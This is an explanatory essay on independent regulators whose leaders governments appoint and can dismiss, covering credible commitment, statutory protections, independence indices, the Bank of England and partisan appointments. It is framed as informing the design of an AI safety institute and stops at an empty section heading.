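# Independent regulators whose heads the government appoints and can remove, and whether the design suits an AI safety institute

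## Why governments create regulators they do not direct

In many developed countries the government appoints the head of a regulator and can dismiss that person, but may not tell the regulator how to decide a case. The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), which enforces competition and consumer law, works this way. The *Establishment Act of the Authority for Consumers and Markets* (2013) gives the chair a seven-year term and requires a minister who dismisses a board member to announce the dismissal in the official gazette. It also bars the minister from giving instructions about individual cases, and bars the board and staff from requesting or accepting them. The minister cannot annul a fine that ACM imposes, even if the minister opposes it.

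Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has a similar arrangement. Under Schedule 4 of the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*, a minister appoints the chair for up to five years and may remove members for incapacity, misbehaviour or failure to carry out their duties. According to the Act's *Explanatory Notes*, this structure ensures that the authority decides independently of government.

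Both bodies are independent regulatory agencies, public bodies that have legal powers over an industry or activity but do not take day-to-day orders from ministers. Majone (1997), in *From the positive to the regulatory state*, uses "independent" in a narrow sense, for agencies that operate outside the central ministries' chain of command. Parliament can still rewrite their statutes, and ministers still pick their leaders.

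The agency gains operational autonomy, the freedom to decide individual cases, methods, staffing and publication without government instruction, within aims that the law or ministers set. Under a protocol on working arrangements from ACM (2015), ministers answer for competition and consumer policy, and ACM answers for carrying out its statutory tasks. This freedom varies in degree. The Dutch minister, for example, supplies ACM's staff.

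A regulator's independence in law can also differ from its independence in practice. Formal independence is the protection from politicians written into law, which researchers can score by reading the statutes. Actual independence is how far an agency decides without political interference. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) compared the two for 16 European regulators and found a link too weak to rule out chance. Formal independence accounted for about 5% of the variation in actual independence. Sweden's financial regulator had strong legal protection but little independence in practice, while Germany's seemed freer than its statute would suggest. A sample of 16 could easily miss a real but modest link, so the finding is best read as a warning against inferring practice from statutes.

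### Four reasons to delegate

The oldest explanation for such agencies is expertise. Ministers and legislators do not know enough to set an electricity tariff, and they lack the time to keep revising it. Legislators also find it harder to agree on a bill the more exactly it specifies who will gain and who will lose, so they set the aim and leave the detail to specialists. Majone (1998), in *The regulatory state and its legitimacy problems*, doubts that this explanation is enough. Politicians write very detailed tax law when they want to, and ministries can hire experts. The need for expertise is a reason to give the work to specialists, but it hardly explains why a minister should not direct them.

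Politicians may also delegate to avoid blame. If a regulator raises water bills, the minister can blame the regulator. Experiments can test whether the public accepts this. But Majone, drawing on the political scientist Morris Fiorina, notes that the more broadly legislators delegate, the less sure they can be of the resulting rules, so cautious legislators should prefer to delegate narrowly.

A government may want to protect a policy from its successor. The political scientist Terry Moe described authority over policy as property that passes to the winner of an election without compensation for the loser. A government that expects to lose can keep some of that authority from its rivals by giving it to an agency. But the agency will also bind its creators if they soon return to power, so the move makes most sense for a government that is likely to lose office and unlikely to regain it quickly.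 Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, tested this on 17 West European countries and seven areas of regulation between about 1950 and 2002. In countries where few institutions could block a change of policy, a high risk of losing office raised the estimated likelihood of a new agency sevenfold when the government could expect a long spell in opposition, but only doubled it when governments tended to return quickly.

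The remaining reason, and the main one for Majone, is credible commitment, which means getting others to believe a promise by giving up the power to break it easily. The government is guarding against the chance that it will later want to break the promise.

### The commitment problem in numbers

Suppose a government has just opened its electricity market to private firms. A firm can build a power station for £100 million, which it cannot recover afterwards because the station has no other use. Running the station over its lifetime will cost another £40 million. The government promises prices that will bring in £160 million, and customers value the electricity at £200 million. (These figures are invented and exclude interest and inflation.) If the government keeps its promise, the firm makes a profit of £20 million and customers gain £40 million.

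Suppose that once the station is built, the government cuts prices so that the firm's revenue falls to £90 million. The firm will keep the station running, since £90 million more than covers the running costs and closing would lose the whole £100 million. The firm ends up £50 million down, while customers end up £110 million ahead. Because customers vote, the government has a reason to make the cut.

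| Outcome | Firm (£ million) | Customers (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| The firm does not build | 0 | 0 |
| The firm builds and the government keeps its promise | +20 | +40 |
| The firm builds and the government cuts prices | −50 | +110 |

The firm expects the cut before it spends anything, so it keeps its money and the country gets no power station. The government would have liked to keep its promise, since £40 million for customers is better than nothing, but it can't make the promise believable when everyone can see that it will later want to make the cut.

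Economists call this time inconsistency. Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, traces the argument to a 1977 article on monetary policy by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, and stresses that it does not depend on bad faith. A government that adjusts its policy to new circumstances for the general good does the same damage, because investors anticipate the adjustment. Elected politicians have particular trouble being believed because they look to the next election and cannot bind the next parliament.

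The problem affects utilities more than most industries because their assets are hard to use for anything else and their customers often include the whole electorate. Majone reports that some economic historians trace the first American state utility commissions to this problem. Cities had regulated utilities throughout the nineteenth century, and investors feared that the cities would impose onerous terms. Nearly thirty states moved regulation to state commissions between 1907 and 1922.

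Now let the government hand pricing to a regulator with a legal duty to let firms recover their costs. The regulator's head does not stand for election and gains nothing from a popular price cut. Write *q* for the probability that someone cuts the price after the firm has built. The firm's expected profit, in millions of pounds, is

20(1 − *q*) − 50*q* = 20 − 70*q*,

which is positive as long as *q* is below 2/7, or about 29%. With a minister setting prices, *q* is close to 1 and the firm expects to lose nearly £50 million. If the regulator's legal duty and long term of office bring *q* down to 10%, the firm expects to make £13 million, and it builds.

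The power of dismissal can undo this. Suppose the firm sees a 30% chance that the government will replace the head with someone who will cut the price, and still sees a 10% risk of a cut if the head stays. Then *q* is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and the firm does not invest because it expects a loss of £5.9 million. In this example, a dismissal risk of about 21% is enough to stop the investment. Even if the government dismisses no one, a head who fears losing the job may cut the price unprompted, and the firm will allow for that too.

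So a good deal depends on how much a dismissal would harm the government. The price cut is worth £70 million to customers, on top of what they gain if the promise holds. Under removal at will, a minister can dismiss the head for any reason or none, and perhaps faces only a few days of bad headlines. Under removal for cause, the minister needs a ground listed in law, such as neglect of duty or misconduct, and may have to defend it in court. That may well outweigh the benefit of the price cut. Majone argues that if ministers can override an agency's decisions with almost no consequences for themselves, the agency is not independent and delegation adds no credibility. The same reasoning applies to dismissal, and more weakly to appointment, because a government that has to wait for a seven-year term to end cannot do much about this year's prices.

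The evidence that governments delegate for this reason is fairly good for Western Europe and poor elsewhere. Gilardi found that the estimated likelihood of a new agency in Western Europe more than tripled when a government privatised its utilities. Opening a utility market to competition also raised the likelihood, but only in countries with few veto players, meaning parties or institutions that must consent to any change of policy. This fits the theory, since a government that cannot easily change its policies is already believable and has less need of an agency. But it is also slightly puzzling, because a government free to change policy is also free to abolish the agency, and research on central banks has found more delegation where there are many veto players. Perhaps abolishing an agency takes enough time and attracts enough publicity to reassure investors that it won't happen easily.

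The commitment explanation fits Latin America less well. In *Agencies' formal independence and credible commitment in the Latin American regulatory state*, Pavón Mediano (2020) studied 104 regulators in eight countries. Privatisation did not predict how much formal independence a regulator had, and utility regulators had no more of it than other economic regulators. Regulators tended to have more formal independence where there were many veto players, as research on central banks has also found. Governments in the region may face the same commitment problem, but it does not seem to have determined how they designed their agencies.

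### Agent or trustee

Political scientists usually describe delegation as a principal giving a task to an agent. The agent has its own aims and knows more about the work than the principal does, so the principal limits the agent's powers, monitors what it does and corrects it. In this account, a regulator's departures from the government's wishes are a loss, and the government can use its powers to appoint and dismiss the regulator's head to help limit them.

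In the power station example, however, a regulator who always did what the government wanted at the time would be worthless to the government, because the firm would not build. The government needs a regulator who will refuse its orders. Majone therefore compares such a regulator to a trustee, who looks after property for somebody else's benefit and does not take orders from the person who handed it over. *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance* (Majone, 2001) makes this fiduciary principle the central element in how such bodies should work.

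Which description fits depends largely on why the government delegated. Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, measure an agency's discretion as the powers it receives minus the controls that politicians keep. A government that delegates to gain expertise loses little by keeping strong controls, but if it wants credibility, later controls undermine the purpose of delegating. Constitutional courts and independent central banks come closest to trustees. National regulators have much less discretion because an ordinary law can reverse their decisions, politicians set their budgets every year, and constitutions rarely protect them. The European Commission resembles a trustee when it enforces treaty rules on competition, which governments can hardly change, and an agent when it applies ordinary EU legislation.

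One test went against the trustee view, which predicts that legislators will give a regulator more freedom where they delegate for credibility. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of EU legislation that gave powers to the Commission, and sorted them by whether the motive was credibility or efficiency. Legislators generally attached more statutory constraints where the motive was credibility. This may be less damaging to the trustee view than it looks, because a detailed statute holds the regulator to the original promise, and investors may find that as reassuring as wide discretion. They would fear a control that the government can use later, whenever it chooses, such as the power to dismiss the regulator's head.

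### The democratic objection

A regulator meant to resist the government may also resist the voters who elected that government. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a legislature holds its power from the people and so cannot hand lawmaking to anyone else. In 1955 the American political scientist Marver Bernstein called the independence of US regulatory commissions a serious danger to democracy, because it replaced the voice of the people with that of the expert. Majone, who defends independent agencies, concedes that elected politicians can hand over their powers but not their legitimacy.

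He replies that a regulator free from daily political control is still accountable. Elected politicians create the agency by statute, define its aims, appoint its leaders and control its budget. Courts check that it stays within the law, and it must give reasons for its decisions, which opens them to criticism. Appointment and removal are part of this accountability because voters choose the government, which chooses the regulator's head and answers for the choice.

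This accountability is weak, though. Appointment gives voters an indirect say only once every five or seven years. Removal for cause covers a head who neglects the job, but not one who does it diligently in a way voters think is wrong. In that case the law can be changed, which is slower, and some countries also have an open procedure for overruling the agency. In Germany, when the Federal Cartel Office forbids a merger, the firms may ask the economics minister to allow it. The minister must obtain the opinion of a second independent body before weighing the loss of competition against the benefits to the whole economy. The minister approved Daimler-Benz's merger with the aerospace company MBB over the office's objection, but such approvals are rare because everyone can see the interference.

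Majone contrasts this with a British case. The first head of the National Rivers Authority, which regulated water pollution, resigned, allegedly because a minister had pressed for lenient treatment of a textile firm near the minister's constituency. Such pressure gives the government control without making it accountable. An open procedure gives it better control and makes it more accountable. Majone wants the procedure to be hard enough to use that investors keep believing the promise, but easy enough that the public has a remedy when a regulator gets things wrong.

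### From the United States to Europe

Independent regulators have a long history in the United States. Europe had few before the 1980s outside fields such as finance, because governments had mostly controlled utilities by owning them. By the end of the 1970s many voters had lost faith in state-owned firms, and privatisation then created private companies, often near-monopolies, that needed regulating. Britain modelled its regulators on American commissions, drawing on the Federal Communications Commission for telecommunications, and other European countries followed Britain. A 1997 EU directive added to the pressure by obliging governments that still owned or controlled telecoms companies to separate regulation from ownership. In 1999 eight of the fifteen member states still held a majority of their national operator. Gilardi estimates that the directive made a new agency about ten times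 as likely.

Governments also copied one another. Holding other influences constant, Gilardi found that a government was three times as likely to create an agency when 90% of the possible agencies in that field already existed as when half did. This supports Thatcher and Stone Sweet's doubt about all four reasons for delegating. They note that politicians had faced technical complexity, unpopular choices and doubts about their promises for decades before the 1980s, but had seldom responded by creating an independent agency. Gilardi and Maggetti argue that imitation better explains why so many countries set up such agencies, while credibility better explains how much formal independence they granted. In Europe, utility regulators have more formal independence than regulators of food safety, medicines or the environment.

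## How operational freedom is written into law

Statutes usually protect a regulator's operational autonomy in several ways, because a minister who loses one means of influence can often turn to another. In *Comparing regulatory agencies* (2009), Hanretty and Koop surveyed 175 regulators in 88 countries about their governing laws to find out how common each protection is. Only about 35% of the agencies they approached replied, and agencies in richer countries were more likely to reply, so the survey's percentages are a rough guide to regulators as a whole.

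### The protections and their gaps

Officials in a ministry act on the minister's behalf, and the minister can take over any case. An agency with separate legal status decides in its own name, and a minister who wants a different outcome needs a specific power to obtain it. *The governance of sector regulators*, a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, reports that 87% of energy regulators in member countries were legally independent bodies in 2018, compared with 50% of air transport regulators. Separate status achieves little by itself, because the agency may still have to follow orders, and a new law can merge it with another body or close it.

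Some laws ban ministers from giving the regulator instructions. Such a ban works best when it also stops the regulator from seeking them, as the Dutch ban does, because a nervous regulator then cannot ask the minister what to do and shift responsibility for the decision. Many laws ban only instructions about individual cases. In Hanretty and Koop's survey, 41% of agencies could receive general policy instructions from the government, 41% could not, and the rest had no rule on the matter. A general instruction can still decide an individual case if it is narrow enough. For example, an order to be lenient with steelmakers is general in form, but in a country with one steelmaker it applies only to that company. A minister can also instruct the regulator's head by telephone, which leaves no written record of the instruction.

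A ban on instructions protects a regulator much less if the minister can overturn its decisions afterwards. At 65% of the agencies in the survey, only a court could reverse a decision. At another 23%, the government could do so under certain conditions, such as a conflict with the national interest, and at 4% it could do so freely. "National interest" can be read broadly, so the protection depends a good deal on whether the government has to give reasons in public.

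Statutory aims limit what the regulator may take into account, and therefore what a minister can usefully ask for. If the law tells an energy regulator to protect consumers, a firm can challenge a decision that the regulator made to save jobs in a marginal constituency. These limits work badly when the aims are many or vague, because nearly any decision will then serve one of them. The government may also keep the right to say what an aim means.

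Funding is harder to protect. A regulator that depends on an annual grant has reason not to annoy the ministry that proposes the grant. A levy on the regulated firms reduces that pressure. Of the surveyed agencies, 35% relied on levies alone, 36% on grants alone and 29% on a mixture. A levy helps less if the government approves its rate or controls how the agency spends it, and the government controlled the budget, alone or jointly with the agency, in 47% of cases. A levy can also leave the regulator dependent on the goodwill of the firms it oversees.

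Most agencies (76%) had sole charge of hiring and firing, and 68% decided their own internal organisation. Governments can still limit this freedom with rules for the whole public sector, such as hiring freezes and pay caps. These do most harm where the regulated firms compete for the same specialists and pay far more. About a quarter of regulators need the government's permission to recruit, according to *Building Independent and Accountable Regulators* (2022), an essay by two OECD analysts in The Regulatory Review. Waiting for permission slows a regulator down even if it is always granted.

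Freedom to publish supports the other protections, because a regulator that can publish its evidence and reasons makes it politically risky for a minister to press for a decision the evidence does not support. A government can weaken this freedom by insisting on seeing drafts first, or by classifying the evidence as confidential. Most independent regulators in the OECD's data publish draft decisions for comment, so anyone can notice if the final version changes without explanation.

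### What governments keep besides personnel

Even a well-protected regulator usually gets some direction on its aims. The OECD found that 59% of regulators could receive government guidance on their long-term strategy, 37% on their work programme and 23% on individual decisions. Britain gives such guidance in public. Under the Energy Act 2013, a minister can issue a statement of strategy and policy that Ofgem, the energy regulator, must take into account. In May 2025 ministers published a strategic steer asking the Competition and Markets Authority to do more to support economic growth. The steer is not binding and leaves individual cases to the authority, but a regulator may well infer from such a steer which decisions the government would prefer.

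A reserve power of direction lets the government give the regulator a binding order in circumstances defined by law. The threat to the regulator's independence depends on how narrow those circumstances are and whether the government must use the power openly.

Governments can also influence regulators less visibly, through their budgets. In a survey of 48 regulators, the OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) found that 88% received their funding one year at a time. More than a quarter could have their budget changed during the year without the legislature's approval, according to The Regulatory Review. Mid-year changes are more worrying than annual funding because a ministry can use them to respond to a particular decision within weeks.

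The government can also change the law. *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives* (Salib and Ghazaleh, 2025) describes how this happened in New Zealand, where stable prices had been the central bank's only aim since 1989. In 2019 a Labour government added a second aim of equal rank, supporting maximum employment, and a new government quickly removed it after taking office in 2023. Neither government needed to dismiss anyone or give the bank an instruction. Legislation is slower and much more visible than a telephone call to the regulator, but it may not take long in a parliamentary system where the government has a secure majority.

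### The Bank of England since 1997

Until 1997 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, set interest rates. On 6 May that year, days after Labour won a general election, the new Chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank of England would set them instead. Allen (2022), in *Models of Central Banking*, treats the resulting statute as an example of a model that spread after inflation fell in the 1980s. Under this model, the government owns the central bank and appoints its leading executives, but the bank manages monetary policy by itself.

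A 1946 law had let the Treasury direct the Bank in the public interest. The central legal change was a short exception to that power, when section 10 of the *Bank of England Act 1998* added the words "except in relation to monetary policy". The Treasury had never used the power, partly because a direction would have become public. Bank officials believed that the Governor would have to resign if the Treasury ever used it, and Salib and Ghazaleh cite a history of the Bank in which officials occasionally dared the Treasury to try. The government removed the power from monetary policy anyway, because even an unused threat was hard to reconcile with a promise of independence.

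Parliament set the Bank of England's aims, which are to maintain price stability and, subject to that, to support the government's economic policy. The Treasury must define these aims in a remit letter at least once a year. The letter sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and the Bank chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet the target. Economists say such a bank has instrument independence but not goal independence.

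The second aim, to support the government's economic policy, gives the Treasury more room because the government can widen it by letter. Remit letters have mentioned energy security and the transition to net zero emissions. The Chancellor told a House of Lords committee in 2021 that the Bank would decide how to support such goals while keeping prices stable. The letters are therefore more guidance than orders, and because the second aim ranks below price stability, the Bank can lawfully put inflation first.

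The nine members of the Monetary Policy Committee each have one vote and set the interest rate by majority. A Treasury official may attend and speak but cannot vote. Under the Act as first passed, according to the Bank of England, the committee consisted of the Governor, two deputy governors, two members appointed by the Bank after consulting the Chancellor, and four outside members appointed by the Chancellor. The government also chooses the Governor and deputies, so it picked seven of the nine members. A third deputy governor has since taken one of the Bank's two seats, so the government now picks eight.

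The Bank can remove a member only with the Chancellor's consent, and only if the member has been absent for more than three months, has gone bankrupt, or is unable or unfit to do the job. Disagreement over interest rates is not a ground for removal. The Governor now serves a single eight-year term and cannot be reappointed. But outside members serve three-year terms and can serve a second, which gives the Chancellor some influence over those who want to stay.

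The Treasury also kept an emergency power. Section 19 of the Act lets it give the Bank directions on monetary policy if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. It must consult the Governor first and lay the order before Parliament. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months in any case. While it lasts, the Bank's statutory aims are suspended. The Treasury has never used this power either. Salib and Ghazaleh compare eight central banks and find such a power at five, including those of Canada, Australia and China. The European Central Bank, the Bank of Japan and the US Federal Reserve are not subject to one.

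One weakness of the arrangement is that the Act does not define monetary policy, the only subject on which the Treasury cannot direct the Bank. During the debates of 1997, a Conservative MP warned that a Chancellor might give a direction on a matter that the committee considered its own, and that a judge would have to settle the dispute. Ministers preferred to leave the term undefined so that the law could cover new methods. Salib and Ghazaleh expect that an English court would largely defer to the Bank's own explanation of a measure's purpose, but no such dispute has yet reached court.

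The government gets explanations instead of control. The Bank publishes the committee's minutes, and if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point in either direction, the Governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor. This arrangement depends on the government being able to state most of what it wants as one public number and leave the rest alone, which is unusual outside monetary policy. A food safety regulator has no equivalent of the 2% target, so a minister has to steer it with written or spoken instructions, and the more exact these are, the closer the minister comes to deciding individual cases.

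### EU bans on instructions

In Britain, Parliament can repeal any of these protections by an ordinary vote. EU members have given up some of that freedom. The EU treaties bar national central banks from seeking or taking instructions from any government, and governments agree not to try to influence them. EU legislation places similar bans on other national regulators.

The European Electronic Communications Code of 2018 bars telecoms regulators from seeking or taking instructions when carrying out their tasks under EU law, and allows only appeal bodies to suspend or overturn their decisions. The Electricity Directive of 2019 bars the staff and management of energy regulators from taking direct instructions from any government or company. Governments may still issue general policy guidelines, but not on the regulator's own powers and duties. A 2019 directive on competition authorities permits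 general policy rules unless they concern a particular inquiry or enforcement case.

The EU's Court of Justice enforced the energy rules against Germany in *Commission v Germany*, decided in September 2021. German law let the federal government set by regulation how the energy regulator should calculate the charges for using electricity and gas networks. The court ruled that EU law reserved this task for the regulator, whose independence protected it from lawmakers as well as ministers. Germany had argued that the government's regulations were general rules, made with the consent of the upper house of parliament, and that democracy required elected politicians to guide the regulator in this way. The court rejected these arguments and found the regulator's independence compatible with democracy, partly because a government or parliament may still appoint the regulator's leaders. Germany changed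 its law in 2023 to give the regulator the disputed powers.

The ruling prevents a German government from doing what New Zealand's governments did. If it dislikes how the regulator sets network charges, it cannot simply pass a law with a different formula, and would have to persuade the other member states to amend the directive. That makes the promise to investors considerably more credible, but it also means German voters cannot change how the charges are set just by electing a different government.

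### Turning statutes into scores

Researchers score such arrangements numerically to compare them across countries. The most widely used method is the index that *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi 2005) applied to 17 West European countries and seven areas of regulation. The index has 21 items in five groups: the agency's head, its board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and whether it shares its powers with others. Each item scores between 0 and 1. For example, a term of over eight years for the head scores 1, a five-year term scores 0.6, and no fixed term scores 0. The overall score is the average of the five group averages.

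One example is Spain's National Commission of Markets and Competition (CNMC), which regulates energy, telecoms and railways and enforces competition law. The first four rows below are based on the Spanish law that created it in 2013, and the last three on the OECD's description of its position in 2018.

| Item | CNMC's legal position | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the president's term | Six years | 0.80 |
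| Renewal | Not allowed | 1.00 |
| Dismissal | Only on grounds listed in law | 0.67 |
| Appointment | By the government, but parliament can veto | 0.25 or 0.75 |
| Control of the budget | Shared with ministries | 0.33 |
| Hiring and firing | Shared with ministries | 0.50 |
| Internal organisation | Changes need a government act | 0.00 |

The CNMC averages 0.68 on the four items about its president but only 0.28 on the three about budget, staff and organisation. A single overall score would hide this gap, which matters because a president whom no minister can dismiss may still lack the staff to investigate anything. The 0.68 average uses the lower of two possible scores for the president's appointment. That item scores 0.25 if the parliamentary veto is treated as a formality, and 0.75 if the veto is taken to mean that government and parliament choose the president jointly.

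The index also has no item on whether the government may give the regulator instructions or on the regulator's freedom to publish, though both matter.

In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* (2012), Hanretty and Koop argued, among other things, that Gilardi's index and its rivals confuse how much power an agency has with how freely it can use that power. In Gilardi's index, the single item on exclusive powers makes up a fifth of the total, as much as all six items on the agency's head together, so the rule on dismissing the head counts for only about 3%. They also objected that Gilardi treats a law with no rule on some point much like a law with a weak rule, even though a country that takes independence for granted may not have bothered to write the rule down.

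Their replacement lets the data set the weights. It borrows a method from educational testing, in which the regulators are the pupils and the legal provisions are the exam questions. Each regulator *i* has an unobserved amount of formal independence, θ*ᵢ*, and its underlying response to item *j* is

*x*\**ᵢⱼ* = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ*θ*ᵢ* + error.

A regulator with a higher value is likely to have a more protective legal provision. The important term, β*ⱼ*, measures how well an item separates more independent regulators from less independent ones. An item with a β near zero gives no information about an agency's other protections. A negative β means the supposedly stronger answer tends to go with weaker protection elsewhere.

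When Hanretty and Koop applied the model to the 175 agencies in the survey, four items did not fit: who appoints the head, who appoints the board, what the agency must report to parliament, and whether it has exclusive powers. They dropped all four. The two appointment items had negative values, so agencies whose leaders the government appoints had, if anything, somewhat stronger protection in other respects. Earlier indices had instead given more points for appointment by parliament. But a government with a majority can usually get its candidate through parliament, and a board may be very partisan where each party fills its own share of the seats. The length of board members' terms was the most informative single item.

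This finding is about how legal provisions cluster. It does not show whether whoever makes the appointment influences the regulator's later decisions, and Hanretty and Koop suggest that appointment may matter more for actual independence than for formal independence.

They also reran Gilardi's analysis with the new scores. Gilardi had found that formal independence rises with a government's risk of losing office, but falls where defeated parties soon return to power. Only the first effect remained with the new scores. For the 16 European regulators that Gilardi and Maggetti compared, the new measure raised the correlation between formal and actual independence only from 0.23 to 0.34, still too weak to rule out chance.

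### Variation by sector and country

Differences between sectors appear under both methods. On Gilardi's index, the average score was 0.41 and the highest 0.83. With political conditions held constant, regulators of electricity and telecoms scored about 0.32 higher than those of food safety, medicines and the environment, and regulators of finance and competition about 0.22 higher. On Hanretty and Koop's measure, the gaps were 0.29 and 0.23. Britain, Ireland, France and Sweden gave their regulators much more formal independence than Germany and Switzerland did. Some regulators don't fit the sector pattern, though. Sweden's medicines regulator scored 0.69 and Spain's electricity regulator only 0.44.

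Part of the gap between sectors arises because Gilardi scores a case as zero when a ministry did the regulating and no separate agency existed, which was true of about a fifth of the cases. When Gilardi modelled the creation of an agency separately from its independence, utility regulators were ahead by only 0.13, and finance and competition regulators had no clear lead. Gilardi puts little trust in this model's estimates, but many governments probably differ less in how they design a food safety agency than in whether they create one.

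*The 2023 Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators*, by Van Langen, Prieto La Noire and colleagues, analyses the OECD's latest survey, which covers 149 regulators in 42 countries but leaves out finance, food and the environment. On the survey's scale from 0 to 6, where 6 is the most independent, the OECD's *Governance of sector regulators* gives averages for member countries of 4.39 in water, 4.36 in energy, 4.30 in telecoms, 4.10 in rail and 3.70 in air transport. The overall average was 4.14, barely up from 4.11 in 2018.

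In the 2018 round, a government body had legal authority to appoint the leaders of most regulators in every sector. The government could also dismiss board members at most regulators, but usually only on grounds set out in advance. Governments have given up little control over the choice of candidates since then. In 2023 an independent panel took part in nominations at only 46% of regulators, and at 59% of telecoms regulators the government nominated leaders without one.

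The worldwide survey of 2009 had similar results. A minister, the government or the head of state appointed 66% of agency heads. The law allowed dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy for 52% of heads, allowed it for any kind of reason for 30%, and had no rule on dismissal for 13%. Hanretty and Koop combined the most common answer to each question to describe a typical regulator. A minister appoints its head for a renewable five-year term, and the government cannot dismiss the head over policy. They did not count how many real agencies have all of these features.

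## How the power to appoint shapes what a regulator does

A minister who may not tell a regulator how to decide can still choose who decides. A minister who wants low energy prices can appoint someone who has campaigned for them, and then has no need to give instructions. This does not break the ban on instructions, and no court will overturn a decision because the head and the minister happen to agree. Most of the protections in a regulator's statute limit what a government can do to a head who disagrees with it, and they do much less to prevent it from appointing one who agrees.

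### The ally principle and its reverse

Political scientists predict that politicians will give more freedom to officials who share their preferences, because such officials are less likely to use that freedom against them. They call this the ally principle. By the same reasoning, the more freedom the law gives a regulator, the more a government gains by appointing an ally to head it.

Suppose a minister wants electricity network charges to rise by 2% a year. A neutral expert at the head of the regulator would choose 6%, and an ally of the minister would choose 3%. (These figures are invented.) Let *f* be the regulator's freedom, from 0 if the minister decides everything to 1 if the head does, and let the result be a weighted average of what the two want:

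rise = 2(1 − *f*) + *f* × (the head's choice).

If *f* is 0.2, charges rise by 2.8% under the expert and 2.2% under the ally, so the minister gains 0.6 percentage points by appointing the ally. If *f* is 0.9, the figures are 5.6% and 2.9%, and the gain is 2.7 points. Appointing an ally may bring the minister some bad headlines, and a gain of 2.7 points is more likely to be worth them than a gain of 0.6. The ally principle follows from the same sums, because raising *f* from 0.2 to 0.9 moves charges 2.8 points further from what the minister wants under the expert, but only 0.7 points under the ally.

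Anthony Bertelli and Sven Feldmann argued in 2007 that the minister's best choice may even be someone more extreme than the minister, because organised interests will press whoever gets the job. If the network companies can persuade any head to allow an extra percentage point, a minister who wants 2% should look for someone who would otherwise allow 1%.

According to the credibility argument for independent regulators, a government that wants investors to believe its promises should appoint someone whose priorities differ from its own. The economist Kenneth Rogoff made this case for central banks in 1985, arguing that the bank should give more weight to stable prices than the government does. Legal independence might also discourage party appointments by making them harder, or by signalling that interference is illegitimate.

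### Party allies at European regulators

*The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) tested which of these predictions fits Western Europe. The study used more than 1,100 annual reports, as well as press releases and websites, to identify 786 people who became chief executives, deputies or board members of regulators in 16 countries between 1996 and 2013. The regulators covered competition, finance, telecoms, energy, food safety, medicines and the environment. Gaps in the data reduced the main analysis to 684 appointments at 92 agencies.

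Ennser-Jedenastik counted an appointee as a government ally if they had a tie to a party then in government. The tie could be membership, a candidacy, a past or present public or party office, or a job as an aide to the party's politicians. Press descriptions of someone as "close to" a party also counted, but only a few cases depended on them, and excluding those cases did not change the results. Ennser-Jedenastik measured formal independence by averaging the two parts of Gilardi's index that deal with the head and the board, on a scale from 0 to 100.

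| Formal independence of the agency | Appointees with ties to a governing party |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 14% |
| Second fifth | 20% |
| Middle fifth | 22% |
| Fourth fifth | 21% |
| Highest fifth | 35% |

Much of the increase comes at the top of the scale. The share of appointees who were government allies also varied by country: 50% in Austria (though of only 18 people), 41% in France, 12% in Britain, and zero in Denmark and Finland.

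Ennser-Jedenastik then controlled for the agency's size and age, the type of post, the year, the number of veto players and the strength of the rule of law, as well as other differences between countries or between areas of regulation. Each extra point of independence raised the odds that an appointee was a government ally by about 3%, so the odds were roughly thirteen times as high at the most independent agency as at the least independent, 87 points below it. For an otherwise typical appointment, the predicted probability rose across that range from 3% to 26% in one version of the model and to 28% in the other. The odds were also nearly three times as high for chief executives as for other senior posts, as one would expect if governments want allies in the most influential positions.

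### Cause, obedience and competence

A correlation like this could also arise because party appointments lead to formal independence. Where patronage is common, meaning that parties give public posts to their associates as a reward or to gain control, governments may need stronger legal protections to convince investors. Ennser-Jedenastik found the same pattern among agencies within a country, which partly answers this objection, because patronage varies mostly between countries. But perhaps 40% of the variation in patronage is within countries, so a government might still write the strongest protections for the fields where its party makes the most appointments.

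Governments may instead be rewarding their friends. Independent agencies may offer good jobs that attract less attention than posts in a ministry, and the top job is both the best reward and the best means of control. Petr Kopecký, Peter Mair and Maria Spirova compared 15 European democracies in 2012 and found that control had overtaken reward as the main reason for party patronage. That supports Ennser-Jedenastik's reading, though the two motives are hard to separate in any single appointment.

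Party ties are also an imperfect sign of obedience. Some never become public, and Hesstvedt (2026), in *Party representation on commissions*, notes that earlier research on government policy commissions recorded only members' current affiliations. Ennser-Jedenastik's coding is better because it includes past careers. But a former minister serving a long term in their last job has little reason to obey anyone. Nor does a party tie imply incompetence. A former energy minister may understand the industry better than any other applicant, and Ennser-Jedenastik does not assume that party appointees do the job worse. Still, governments' own allies outnumbered people with ties to the opposition by about three to one in the sample, and governments that wanted only political experience would presumably have appointed more of their opponents.

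The study did not examine what the appointees decided, but research on American commissions offers some limited evidence. Daniel Ho found in 2007 that party affiliation strongly predicted votes at the Federal Communications Commission, even after allowing for the appointing president's party. *Study: Partisanship among SEC commissioners rose to all-time high* (Miller, 2023) summarises later research on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Partisanship there rose because more partisan commissioners replaced less partisan ones, and it was detectable in the wording of new rules as well as in votes. Both commissions reserve seats for a second party, so their members may behave in a more partisan way than the head of a European regulator would.

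The United States has also placed political appointees in agencies that previously had none outside Senate-confirmed posts. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Precedent abandoned*, 16 federal agencies and subagencies with no such appointees between 2009 and 2024 had at least one by March 2026. They include the Internal Revenue Service and the National Archives. The numbers are small, and many of these bodies are not regulators.

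Ennser-Jedenastik also sees a democratic case for appointing allies. Voters elected the government to carry out a programme, and if it has handed much of the state to independent bodies, it may be able to carry out that programme only by appointing people it trusts to run them. This defence is awkward for a regulator meant to keep an earlier promise to investors, who wanted protection from that sort of responsiveness.

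### Procedures and the ways round them

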